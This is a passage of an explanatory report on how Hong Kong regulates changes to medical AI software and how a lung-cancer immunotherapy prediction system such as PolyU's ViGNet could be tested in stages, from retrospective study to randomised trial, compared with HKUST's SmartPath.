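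The rules treat some changes to a listed product differently from others. If the same software recalculates a patient's prediction from a new scan, the device has not changed. If PolyU retrains the network on hospital data and releases the result, doctors are using a different model. Under the guidance, manufacturers that retrain a fixed model on data collected after its launch must define how often they will do so.

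Manufacturers must also report changes to a device's intended use, performance specifications, input types, workflow, choice of AI model or degree of human involvement. The department's examples are adding blood oxygen readings to a device that already uses CT scans and heart signals, and removing the specialist's review of the results. By the same logic, PolyU would have to report adding CT scans to ViGNet, or letting the app send treatment advice that no doctor had checked. PharmaLex's *Hong Kong paves the way for mandatory regulatory framework for medical devices* adds that, before changing software, manufacturers use a flowchart to decide whether the change is major or minor.

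An update can make a model more accurate overall but less accurate for some patients, and a regulator who saw only the overall figure would miss the decline. Suppose a test group has 800 patients with adenocarcinoma and 200 with squamous cell carcinoma, and the old version is right for 80% of each. If the new version is right for 85% of the patients with adenocarcinoma but only 70% of those with squamous cell carcinoma, overall accuracy still rises from 80% to 82%.

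The requirements are stricter for software that continues to learn while hospitals use it. The manufacturer has to describe the learning process in its application, detect abnormal results and control software versions so that each hospital can return to an earlier one. New data must meet the same inclusion criteria as the original training data. A model trained on NSCLC, for example, should not start learning from patients with small cell lung cancer.

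A digital twin could fall between these categories. Pash and colleagues' brain cancer twin used the same equation for every patient but re-estimated its settings from each patient's scans. This could count as an ordinary calculation, because the method stays fixed, or as learning, because the software then behaves differently for that patient. The 2024 guidance does not mention digital twins. The department revised it that November to add requirements on how to classify AI devices, according to Sunflare's newsletter on Hong Kong medical devices. PolyU would have to explain what "continuously updated" means before anyone could tell which requirements apply.

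### Stages of testing

Developers usually test medical AI in stages, because mistakes do more harm once doctors act on the output. Each stage has a guideline that lists what researchers should report. Following the guideline makes a study easier to judge, but a fully reported study can still be weak.

| Stage | Question | Reporting guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Do the predictions match what happened to past patients? | TRIPOD+AI |
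| Silent prospective run | Do they stay accurate for new patients, with data as they arrive? | TRIPOD+AI |
| Supervised early use | Can doctors use the software safely, and does it change their decisions? | DECIDE-AI |
| Randomised comparison | Do patients do better when doctors use it? | SPIRIT-AI for the plan, CONSORT-AI for the results |

ViGNet's 82.55% comes from the first stage, and PolyU has not announced results from any later stage. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, lists 27 items that studies of prediction models should report. They include where the data came from, how the researchers chose the sample size and how well the model performed, including in different groups of patients.

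In a silent run, the software makes predictions for current patients, but their doctors do not see the predictions. Each one is stored with its date, and months later the researchers compare it with the outcome. Because the outcomes are not yet known when the predictions are stored, nobody can adjust the model to fit them. The researchers also learn how often reports arrive late or files fail to open. If 200 patients start immunotherapy and only 120 have both a usable slide and a gene expression profile, ViGNet can help at most 60% of the 200, however accurate it is.

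A silent run of ViGNet would need several hospitals. If each started ten suitable patients on immunotherapy a month, one hospital would take two and a half years to enrol 300 patients and six would take five months, plus the time to see who responds. With 90 responders among the 300, an AUC of 0.8255 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.77 to 0.88. The researchers would also have to decide in advance what to do if the symptom software detects an emergency, since it would be wrong to keep that from the patient's doctor.

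### SmartPath as a local comparison

HKUST has published more evidence of hospital testing for SmartPath, an AI system for pathologists that it launched in October 2025. The university trained it on more than half a million whole-slide images from 34 tissue sites, according to Asia News Network's *Hong Kong researchers unveil AI system to support cancer diagnosis* (2025). SmartPath handles over 100 tasks, including classifying tumours, predicting survival and drafting reports. One of its two main models combines slides with written reports and gene activity, inputs similar to ViGNet's.

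HKUST says that SmartPath was more than 95% accurate in a prospective study at Nanfang Hospital, where researchers also developed LIRA. The study covered several cancers, including lung cancer, and other hospitals in mainland China and Hong Kong are now testing the system. PolyU has not named a hospital or reported a prospective result for its own system.

The 95% figure cannot be compared with ViGNet's 82.55% because Asia News Network does not say how many patients took part or which of the 100 tasks the 95% refers to. If the task was recognising a type of cancer, the answer was already on the slide and a pathologist could confirm it within days. Response to immunotherapy also depends on how the immune system behaves over the following months.

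Liang Li, who heads the hospital's pathology department, says SmartPath's preliminary reports have significantly shortened the time to diagnosis. This suggests that pathologists saw the output. Faster diagnosis is a benefit, but it does not show that patients lived longer or received better treatment. SmartPath's developers keep refining their algorithms with incoming hospital data, so the accuracy figure applies only to the version they tested.

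### From early use to a randomised trial

In supervised early use, a small group of doctors sees the predictions but remains responsible for every decision. For the PolyU system, an oncologist could write down a treatment plan, look at the prediction and then record the final plan. Under the DECIDE-AI reporting guideline, published in 2022, researchers report who used the software, how closely those users followed it and what errors occurred. In I3LUNG, doctors' predictions with the AI were very close to the AI's own, which is a reason to check whether doctors follow the software too readily. Researchers could add invented cases with wrong predictions and count how many of those predictions the doctors reject.

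Early use can reveal common problems but cannot rule out rare ones. If the software is used for 50 patients without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be nearly 6% (at the usual 95% confidence level). The software could also look safe because doctors ignored it.

Only a comparison of outcomes can show whether patients benefit, and it has to be large because the software will change treatment for only some of them. For example, if the software changes treatment for one patient in five and raises the chance of response for each of them by 25 percentage points, the average gain across all patients is 5 points. If 30% of patients respond under usual care, a trial would need almost 1,400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain. If the software changed treatment for only one in ten, the trial would need about 5,400 in each.

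To keep the two groups' care separate, the researchers could randomly assign whole hospitals, as PRO-TECT did with cancer practices. But patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. If each hospital enrolled 50 patients, even a correlation of 0.02 between their outcomes would roughly double the number of patients the trial needs.

A trial of the whole PolyU system would also not show whether its most ambitious part, the treatment predictions, helps patients. If patients made fewer emergency visits, the symptom diary alone might be the reason, as it was in Basch and colleagues' trials. A better design would compare four groups: usual care, the app alone, the treatment predictions alone, and both.

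SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, both from 2020, adapt the standard guidelines for randomised trials to AI. Under them, researchers also report how they handled poor or missing inputs, how doctors used the output and which version of the software they tested. The version matters because PolyU expects its system to keep changing. A trial of this size could take years, and by then hospitals might be buying a different model from the one tested.
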